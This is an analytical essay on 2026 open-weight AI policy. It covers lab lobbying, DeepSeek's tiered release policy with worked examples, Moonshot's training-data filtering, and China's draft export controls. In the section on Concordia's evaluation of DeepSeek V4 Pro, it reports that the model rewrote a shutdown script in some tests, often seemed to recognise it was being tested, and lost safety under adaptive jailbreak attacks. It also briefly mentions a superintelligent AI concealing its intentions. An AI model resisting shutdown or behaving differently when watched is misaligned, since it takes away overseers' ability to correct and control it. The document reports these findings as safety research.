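The letter's supporters also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. An executive at Replit, a programming platform that signed, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Dismissing arguments because of their proponents' financial interests would exclude almost everyone in the dispute.

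### Signs of sincere and strategic advocacy

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than whether it stands to gain. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most paying customers. It asked for mandatory testing just six weeks after the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill with independent tests of its own models and penalties for violations, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither.

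Amodei had described his two main worries in an essay about six months before the dispute, so he did not invent them in response to Kimi K3. All this suggests that Anthropic's concern is sincere, but a company can sincerely favour rules that also help its business.

The evidence about private lobbying is less favourable to the labs. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The phrase "or their allies" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic was ever involved. Amodei denied only that Anthropic had sought a ban on open weights, and he openly supported other measures against Chinese developers. His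 statement and the New York Times report could therefore both be true. A private request from Anthropic for a ban would be strong evidence of strategic advocacy, but none is publicly known.

OpenAI's conduct looks more strategic. If the New York Times report is right, the company sought restrictions on Chinese rivals and then signed a letter opposing premature restrictions on open models.

### Whether the warnings backfired

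Opponents of restrictions won the initial dispute. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist. The Decoder reported that, after the industry's outcry, the administration instead shifted its attention to making American models more competitive.

The labs' advocacy probably helped their opponents organise. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their market position. Nvidia's alliance grew from a handful of members to more than 230.

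But the administration had other reasons to hold back. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. The talk of a ban came largely from officials who worried about China, and it would probably have started after Kimi K3 whatever the labs said. Most of the backlash was against a ban, which Amodei also opposed.

The greater harm may have been a missed chance to agree on testing. The signatories supported rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wanted to make it compulsory, yet the August framework did not include even voluntary federal tests for open models. The suspicion also lasted at least until November, when *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) linked the labs' warnings to the commercial threat from cheaper Chinese models.

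### Waiting for a first serious incident

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August, Alexander advised people who worry about AI safety not to fight over open weights yet. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he thinks the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and is eager to act, perhaps too eager, once a small one has happened. Advocates should therefore use their limited influence to seek early restrictions only where waiting for the first incident would be too late.

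By this test, he supports acting early against a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He would wait to act against hacking. Criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. Defenders with open models might also do better than he expects, and he thinks the benefits of openness justify giving them the chance.

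Alexander's argument is harder to make for biological weapons. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, don't scale to mass killing. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and impose a ban.

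Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving very fast, so nobody might attempt an attack in the short time AI takes to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts normally happen at random about once every five years and that this transition takes one year. The chance of at least one attempt in that year would be only about 18%, so the world would probably get no warning. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If they became five times as frequent, the chance of a warning would rise to about 63%, which still leaves more than a one-in-three chance of none. He also expects hacking alone to get the public's attention.

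A ban after an incident would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. Defenders could at least fix the flaws involved in a cyberattack, but after a biological attack, the model that had helped the attacker would still be available to the next attacker.

People might also not recognise that an early incident involved an open model. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and reported what it found. No developer could do that for an open model running on a criminal's own machine.

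## DeepSeek and Moonshot adopt conditions for release

No measure the White House had adopted by August 2026 could make a Chinese company test a model before publishing its weights, but by December two Chinese companies had set their own limits. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which of its models it may release as open weights.

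A year before DeepSeek's policy, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) recorded no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the new policy as China's first frontier AI policy to deal specifically with open weights.

### How DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes it in detail. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and wants to manage the risks without losing the benefits. The procedure has five main parts.

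1. DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its open weights separately. A model that it approves for its website and programming interface still needs approval before anyone can download it.
2. It tests the model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
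3. If it plans to publish the weights, it runs guardrail-free tests in all four areas.
4. It compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns a level from L1 to L3.
5. It estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
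| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free tests and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a limit on the risk DeepSeek will accept, and a red-line analysis compares that limit with the risk that remains after safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable at any level, it won't proceed with the release. It can pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

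According to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The definition includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or build other AI systems on their own. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that tends to do so, so it tests the two separately.

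### One model at three levels

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each risk area. The numbers below are invented, and DeepSeek may not reduce its tests in each area to a single score.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 90 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
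| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, so the new model's hacking score alone is enough to require the stricter procedure, even though the model is weaker on average than the strongest open model (54.5 against 58.75).

DeepSeek could put this model on its website, behind filters, while it decided whether to release the weights. Before deciding, it would carry out a red-line analysis for hacking. If the analysis found that the model could break into a small company's network without help, the ethics committee might refuse to approve the release. DeepSeek might then retrain the model without some of its cyberattack material and test it again.

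If the model had scored 90 for hacking, it would have been at L3. DeepSeek could then publish the weights only if its analysis showed a clear margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

Now suppose the model stays at 78 and DeepSeek waits. Two months later another company publishes an open model that scores 80 for hacking. DeepSeek's model is exactly as dangerous as before, but it is now at L1 in every area, so DeepSeek can publish it under the ordinary procedure.

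### The moving reference point

Marginal risk is a reason to treat the model more leniently after the rival's release, because an attacker can download the rival's model instead. But every stronger release raises the baseline against which marginal risk is measured.

Suppose that a score measures the actual danger in one risk area, that the leading closed model's score rises 5% a month, and that the strongest open model is always six months behind. DeepSeek releases a model that scores 95% as high as the strongest open one, and it has a red line at a score of 150.

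| Month | Leading closed model | Strongest open model | DeepSeek's L1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| 6 | 134 | 100 | 95 |
| 12 | 180 | 134 | 127 |
| 18 | 241 | 180 | 171 |
| 24 | 323 | 241 | 229 |

No monthly step is larger than 5%, but after two years the strongest open model is 3.2 times as dangerous as at the start. By month 18, DeepSeek's model has crossed the red line but is still at L1. The L3 boundary also rises from 100 to 323 over the two years, so a model that scores 100 would have faced the strictest conditions at the start but would be at L1 by month 12.

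DeepSeek's L1 releases do not cause this increase, because they are weaker than a model people can already download. The reference point rises when DeepSeek approves an L2 or L3 model or when another company publishes a stronger one. Because other companies can raise it, DeepSeek cannot keep its standard steady just by being cautious.

Real increases can be much larger than 5%. On one hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% and its predecessor 33%. If those had been the strongest open models on the test, a DeepSeek model scoring 50% would have been at L2 before Moonshot's release and at L1 afterwards. (GLM-5.3 was already available, so the actual change in the reference point was probably smaller.)

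The levels also become less useful as open models catch up with closed ones. L2 applies to models in the gap between the strongest open model and the closed frontier. If that gap closes, a new model either falls below both and needs only the ordinary assessment, or matches both and must meet the conditions for L3.

A comparison of abilities can also leave out differences in price. AISI estimated that running DeepSeek V4-Pro through a simulated attack cost about 1/39 as much as running GLM-5.2. A weaker model this cheap could still add to the danger, because a criminal could afford to use it against many more targets.

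### How red lines and cumulative records could help

The first of DeepSeek's two ways to limit this drift is the red-line analysis. If the red line stays at 150, a model that scores 171 is over it, however many stronger models other companies have published. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute.

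However, the red-line analysis starts at L2, so the L1 model in the table could cross the line without undergoing that analysis. DeepSeek could still stop the release if its ordinary assessment found the remaining risk unacceptable. A simple improvement would be to compare every open-weight candidate, including those at L1, with the red lines.

The other protection is a written risk estimate. For each type of harm, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The cumulative contribution is meant to show the total effect of a series of small additions. In the table above, it would show that the danger had more than tripled.

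This works only if DeepSeek keeps the same starting point for several years and counts other companies' releases as well as its own. It also has to be willing to refuse a release because the total is too high, even when that release adds little to it. A rival that publishes anyway may make the refusal seem pointless.

### Who can check the decisions

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reported that they come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

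These arrangements could prevent careless releases, but DeepSeek employees make the final decision. An outside expert can advise the committee but has no veto. Several committee members come from teams with an interest in releasing models.

ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. That makes the L3 condition hard to check. An outsider might learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin without learning how large it was or how it was measured. Numerical limits would not necessarily be better, since a precise limit on a poor test can mislead, but DeepSeek could at least describe in advance what evidence would count as crossing a risk threshold.

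The level also depends on which tests DeepSeek uses. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it found that the model did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, including a hacking test. A company that chose its tests badly, or to get the result it wanted, could place a model at L1 when other tests would place it at L2.

DeepSeek's most useful commitment for outsiders is to publish a model card with each general-purpose model. The card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas, summarise the results (including any outside tests) and explain the decision to release. Researchers can download the weights and try to reproduce those results. If they find that a model can do something DeepSeek reported it could not, they will have good evidence of a failure, but it will be too late to withdraw the weights.

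Researchers can also grade the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded other companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. But a good grade would not show that the committee had followed the policy.

In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), 刘 doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. Anthropic gave good reason for that doubt when it withdrew its commitment to pause. SB 53 at least requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but its threshold appears to exclude DeepSeek.

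### What Concordia found in DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek received an outside assessment that gives some idea of how the rules might work. It had hired Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its main model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and the payment was agreed in advance and did not depend on the result. These terms were better than METR's when it reviewed the tests of gpt-oss, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

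Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested, counting biology and chemistry separately. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human benchmarks on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

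On these results, V4 Pro would probably be at L1 in every area under the new policy, so DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The policy would have placed almost no burden on the company if it had applied in August. Its first serious test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish a model at L2 or L3.

Concordia's results on safeguards were more worrying:

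- When attackers adapted their methods to get past the safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- External guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology.
- In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The guardrails stay on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads the model gets the weaker protection. This supports DeepSeek's decision to assess open weights separately. It also shows a limit of the levels, which are based on how a model's capabilities compare with its rivals'. V4 Pro can be less capable than GLM-5.3 and still be easier to misuse in some circumstances.

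The shutdown result might not carry over to real use, because Concordia found that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), published a month earlier, also reported that a Chinese safety group had seen DeepSeek's latest model disable software meant to shut it down. The group found that the model's safety controls had improved since earlier versions.

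Concordia tested the model through a programming interface and did not retrain the weights. Its tests without guardrails therefore show roughly what an ordinary user could do with a downloaded copy, but not what an expert could achieve by fine-tuning the model for hacking or biology, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. DeepSeek's tests without guardrails could have the same gap unless the company also modifies the weights.

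The evaluation also came more than three months after the date in the model's name, too late to influence that release. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent, another Chinese developer, had outside firms test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Testing before release is better for open weights because the developer can still act on a bad result.

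### What Moonshot's filtering bought

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. The Next Web reported in October that removing cyberattack material from training had reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

If the test had 200 tasks, the filtered model would solve 162 of them, compared with 181 without filtering and 66 for its predecessor. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. People who download K3.1 Pro still get a model that is far better at hacking than any they could get from Moonshot before.

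The reduction may matter more in a long attack, where one failure can end the attempt. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score. It would then complete the whole attack 37% of the time without the filtering and 12% with it. If it could try each step twice, the figures would rise to 91% and 69%. This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and failures are independent, though in practice the model might fail repeatedly at the same kind of task. Still, the filtering probably protects more against an attacker who must avoid being noticed than against one who can keep trying.

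If the 19 lost tasks required specialised attack techniques, the filtering may have stopped the model from doing some of the most harmful things, but if they were scattered across the test, it only made the model a little less reliable.

The change carries over to the downloaded weights, unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers. But it may not last as long as the biology filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot's score measures what the model could do as released. Someone would have to fine-tune the model on attacks to learn how much of the lost ability would return.

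Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after it released the model. Twelve days of hosted use might reveal an obvious problem but would give defenders little time to fix their software. It is unclear whether Moonshot delayed the weights for safety reasons.

There is little evidence that Western labs inspired the filtering. Moonshot may have followed gpt-oss's example, but by October American officials had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, which gave Moonshot a separate reason to look careful about hacking.

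### What the resemblance to other frameworks proves

DeepSeek's policy has more in common with earlier documents, as the following comparison shows.

| Document | Main risks | How it sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, loss of control | Comparison with other models, then red lines |
| EU code, July 2025 | The same four, plus radiological and nuclear risks | Measurable tiers that each company defines |
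| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems | Tests in each area |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Fixed levels of capability, such as High |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

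DeepSeek's policy most closely matches the EU code. It uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and nearly the same list of risks. Like the code, it calls for tests without the usual safeguards and for a margin of safety. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have arrived at this combination independently.

DeepSeek's policy also shares features with American frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies, none of them Chinese, and lists capability thresholds, protection of model weights and deployment safeguards among their shared elements. The policy has a version of each, and its two reference points resemble those OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

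How these ideas spread is harder to establish. The only direct link in the press accounts is to the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which itself drew on Western sources. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a report from the laboratory on applying the framework, cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. It takes from Google the distinction between AI that helps a human hacker and AI that carries out an attack alone.

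The consultancy Concordia is another likely link. Its staff knew of OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, and it evaluated V4 Pro for DeepSeek. The European AI Office had also chosen it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. Ideas from both American labs and the EU could therefore have reached DeepSeek through Concordia.

A Chinese national standards committee, TC260, also published its own guidance in September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes principles for grading AI risks and warns about automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI. DeepSeek could also have wanted to prepare for the EU's new enforcement powers, reassure foreign customers or satisfy Chinese officials.

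The resemblance therefore shows that DeepSeek adopted an international approach to managing AI risk that leading labs had helped create. This is spillover to an open-weight developer that no American law covers. It does not show that any one lab's action caused the policy, or that DeepSeek would have done nothing without the labs. Similar wording also doesn't show whether DeepSeek will withhold a model if it fails the policy's conditions.

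### The announcements of 30 November

Three days before DeepSeek published its policy, Anthropic and OpenAI called for a more cautious pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when the labs can show adequate safeguards.

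The American announcements cannot explain most of the content of DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek could hardly have designed the policy, set up a committee and written a 12-page summary in three days, and Concordia had published its evaluation on 25 November, five days before the announcements. 程 discussed the three companies together, which could make the policy look like a reply, and the announcements may have affected when DeepSeek published it or how journalists received it.

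### Whether restraint lets followers catch up

A common objection to delays such as Anthropic's is that they mainly help competitors. If the leading labs slow down and open-weight developers don't, open models get closer to the frontier, and the same dangers arise anyway, with less careful companies in charge.

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability. If every leading closed lab delayed its next model by six weeks and Moonshot kept its pace, the gap could shrink to 51 days. DeepSeek is further behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported an eight-month gap for V4 Pro in April, and a six-week delay would close less than a fifth of it.

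But Moonshot's next model would not arrive any sooner in this example. The delay shortens the time defenders have between a closed model and its open equivalent. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview six weeks later and Zhipu had still released GLM-5.3 on the same day, Glasswing's partners would have had six weeks less to find and fix flaws. A lab that delays training for safety should therefore try not to delay defensive work as well.

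A delay might also slow the followers. Companies that train on the outputs of closed models, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing, have to wait for those models. Other developers learn from the leaders' published methods or copy their products. Nobody knows how much the open models' progress depends on the leaders' work, so the gap might shrink by less than six weeks.

Anthropic's delay is probably too small to change much either way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals have not stopped training. The objection would be much stronger against a year-long pause by one company.

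DeepSeek's policy complicates the objection, because its L3 boundary depends on leading closed models. If the leading labs held back, DeepSeek would face stricter conditions under its own policy as it caught up. In the earlier example, the closed frontier started at 100 and the strongest open model at 75. If the closed labs stopped releasing stronger models for six months and DeepSeek built a model a third better than the best open one, that model would reach 100 and fall under L3. If the closed labs had instead kept improving at 5% a month, the frontier would have reached 134 and the same model would have fallen under L2.

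The policy would help only if DeepSeek kept to it after reaching the frontier, when publishing the weights would bring the company the most attention and customers. DeepSeek could also revise the levels, as Anthropic revised its commitment to pause.

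## China's government and the export of model weights

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, but it has to obey the Chinese government. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. No Western government has that power over DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models, and told companies to start registering exports of them immediately.

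### Who makes the leading open models

In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in general ability, well ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at hacking. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish widely used models. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

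Western law does little to constrain these companies. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers in principle, but the Commission has not publicly held a Chinese developer to the Act's systemic-risk duties, and California's SB 53 covers only models trained with very large amounts of compute. Cheung and Wang (2026) found in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Chinese scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei wrote in June that American law treats weights on a site like Hugging Face as published, so Chinese models can spread worldwide without barriers.

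Chinese officials can tell a company to delay releasing model weights while it still has the only copy, whereas the US government can punish the company through sanctions or a trade blacklist only after the weights are released.

### Why Beijing has favoured openness

China's government is known for censorship, yet it supports the release of model weights, which it can't recall. Cheung and Wang think the main reason is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's compute. When Chinese companies publish weights, developers everywhere can improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Open weights are also useful for security, because a ministry, bank or army that holds them can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off.

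Exporting model weights also has diplomatic benefits for China. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Zhang argued that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

The companies have their own reasons for releasing weights. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, a director there, said its leaders changed their minds because DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous through an open release and still earn money from it. He added that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning a hosted service run by a Chinese company. This is unusually direct testimony that one lab's release decision moved another towards openness.

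Support for openness isn't unanimous, though. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its best Qwen models.

### From the July meeting to the October draft

The idea of sorting open models into tiers came from legal scholars. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with a regulator.
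- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems.

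In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned at the time that nothing had been decided and the evidence consisted of reported meetings and one unofficial roundtable proposal.

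On 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and sharing. Webster pointed out that this speech offered four views on AI, and that the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Xi also wanted better safeguards against loss of control. Some observers took the speech as a final decision in favour of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" was weaker evidence of a new policy than it seemed, because it first appeared in a 2017 government plan, before today's language models.

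Ten days later, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and the government did not stop it. But the ministry continued its talks. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls.

### What the draft requires of published weights

The October proposal would revise a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the proposal would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. The 23 AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

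The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to the main ways in which Chinese AI reaches foreigners.

| How the technology leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a model through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| The company has already published the weights | Not covered |
| The company publishes the weights of a restricted model | Licence required, but granted automatically |
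| The company installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence required, possibly automatic |
| The company installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence required |
| The company exports a prohibited technology | Not allowed |

The claim that open releases would get almost automatic approval is correct and comes from the ministry. Its spokesperson said they would "basically" be 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported that future open releases could get automatic licences.

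This order of strictness makes more sense as a way to keep track of valuable technology without damaging China's open-source strategy than as a way to prevent misuse. A company that installs a restricted model for one known customer in Brazil would need an ordinary licence, although it could check who the customer was and what the model was for. If it published the same weights to everyone, including criminals, approval would be automatic, and the customer could then download them.

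The prohibited entries could matter more for safety. They include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. The spokesperson did not explain whether a general-purpose model that can write attack code counts as malicious-code technology. If the ban covers only specialised hacking tools, GLM-5.3 is unaffected, but a broader reading could prohibit publishing the most capable models altogether. Automatic licences are only for restricted technology, and prohibited technology cannot be licensed.

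Another ban depends on training data. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that companies could not export a model of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Exports of models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would be restricted. These rules protect Chinese secrets that someone might extract from a model, but they would not cover a model trained on biology or hacking material from the public internet.

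### The thresholds

Yuyuan Tantian gave three examples of the draft's numerical tests: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. The figures reported abroad are therefore accurate, but the account did not say whether a model must meet all the tests or only one.

How many models the draft covers depends heavily on whether a model must meet one of its tests or all of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China, which puts it 40% above the limit on size. But many large models use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, so training them takes less compute than their size suggests. If a model of Kimi K3's size used 50 billion parameters at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, training it would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the limit on compute.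 The draft already covers the size of model that Chinese companies publish if one test is enough. It may cover almost no Chinese models if all the tests must be met, since the three models Epoch AI was tracking above 10^26 operations in May were all American. Caixin described the rule as a restriction on models above two trillion parameters, which suggests that size alone is enough.

The compute figure is the same as in California's laws and President Biden's 2023 executive order. It is a round number, so the match is only weak evidence that Chinese officials borrowed it. If they did, they probably took it from American governments and not from a lab's safety policy.

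The top-ten test has the same weakness as DeepSeek's levels, because a model could drop out of the top ten, and perhaps no longer be subject to the controls, without becoming less dangerous. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That policy makes sense for protecting an industrial lead but not for preventing misuse.

### Registration and the first releases

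The revised export catalogue is still a draft, but the October notice introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology (商务部 [Commerce Ministry], 2026). The requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must give details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

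The form suits the sale of a factory process better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination. The notice's list of required information doesn't include test results, and companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. Officials learn from registration that a release is coming, which is useful, but they don't learn how dangerous the model is.

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. They did so within six days of the notice, so the procedure was at least quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration was not DeepSeek's first permission to operate abroad.

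Stronger models also came out after the notice. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Neither model's developer was among the two companies that Yuyuan Tantian named. Whether or not the developers registered, the new system did not stop the weights of two of the most capable open models from being released.

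Public comments closed on 15 November. The notice set no date for the final catalogue.

### What the government wants from the controls

Keeping valuable technology at home is probably the strongest motive. The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and CSET saw the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. The October notice lists AI alongside solar panels and gene therapy, two other industries in which China has technology to protect. Officials' interest in punishing leaks and theft also fits this motive.

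Bargaining with Washington is a plausible second motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connected the proposal to competition with the United States. The ministry denied that the proposal was aimed at any country, and a policy recap on the site Personal Learnings gives the denial some support. It distinguishes the catalogue, which covers civilian technology, from China's separate controls on goods with military uses, which China has used to retaliate in trade disputes. However, the state media outlet Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the new system would support China in the global contest over technology and let regulators cut off particular transfers. That state media publicized this suggests that at least some people in Beijing value the leverage.

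Domestic security is harder to assess. Webster doubts the common view among foreign observers that the Communist Party will turn against open models once dissidents can use them. His reasons are that the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people, and that running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger.

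A senior engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people have the compute to threaten China with a published model. This argument is weaker for hacking, because AISI's cost estimates suggest that a criminal could cheaply run a long attack with GLM-5.2 without owning a data centre.

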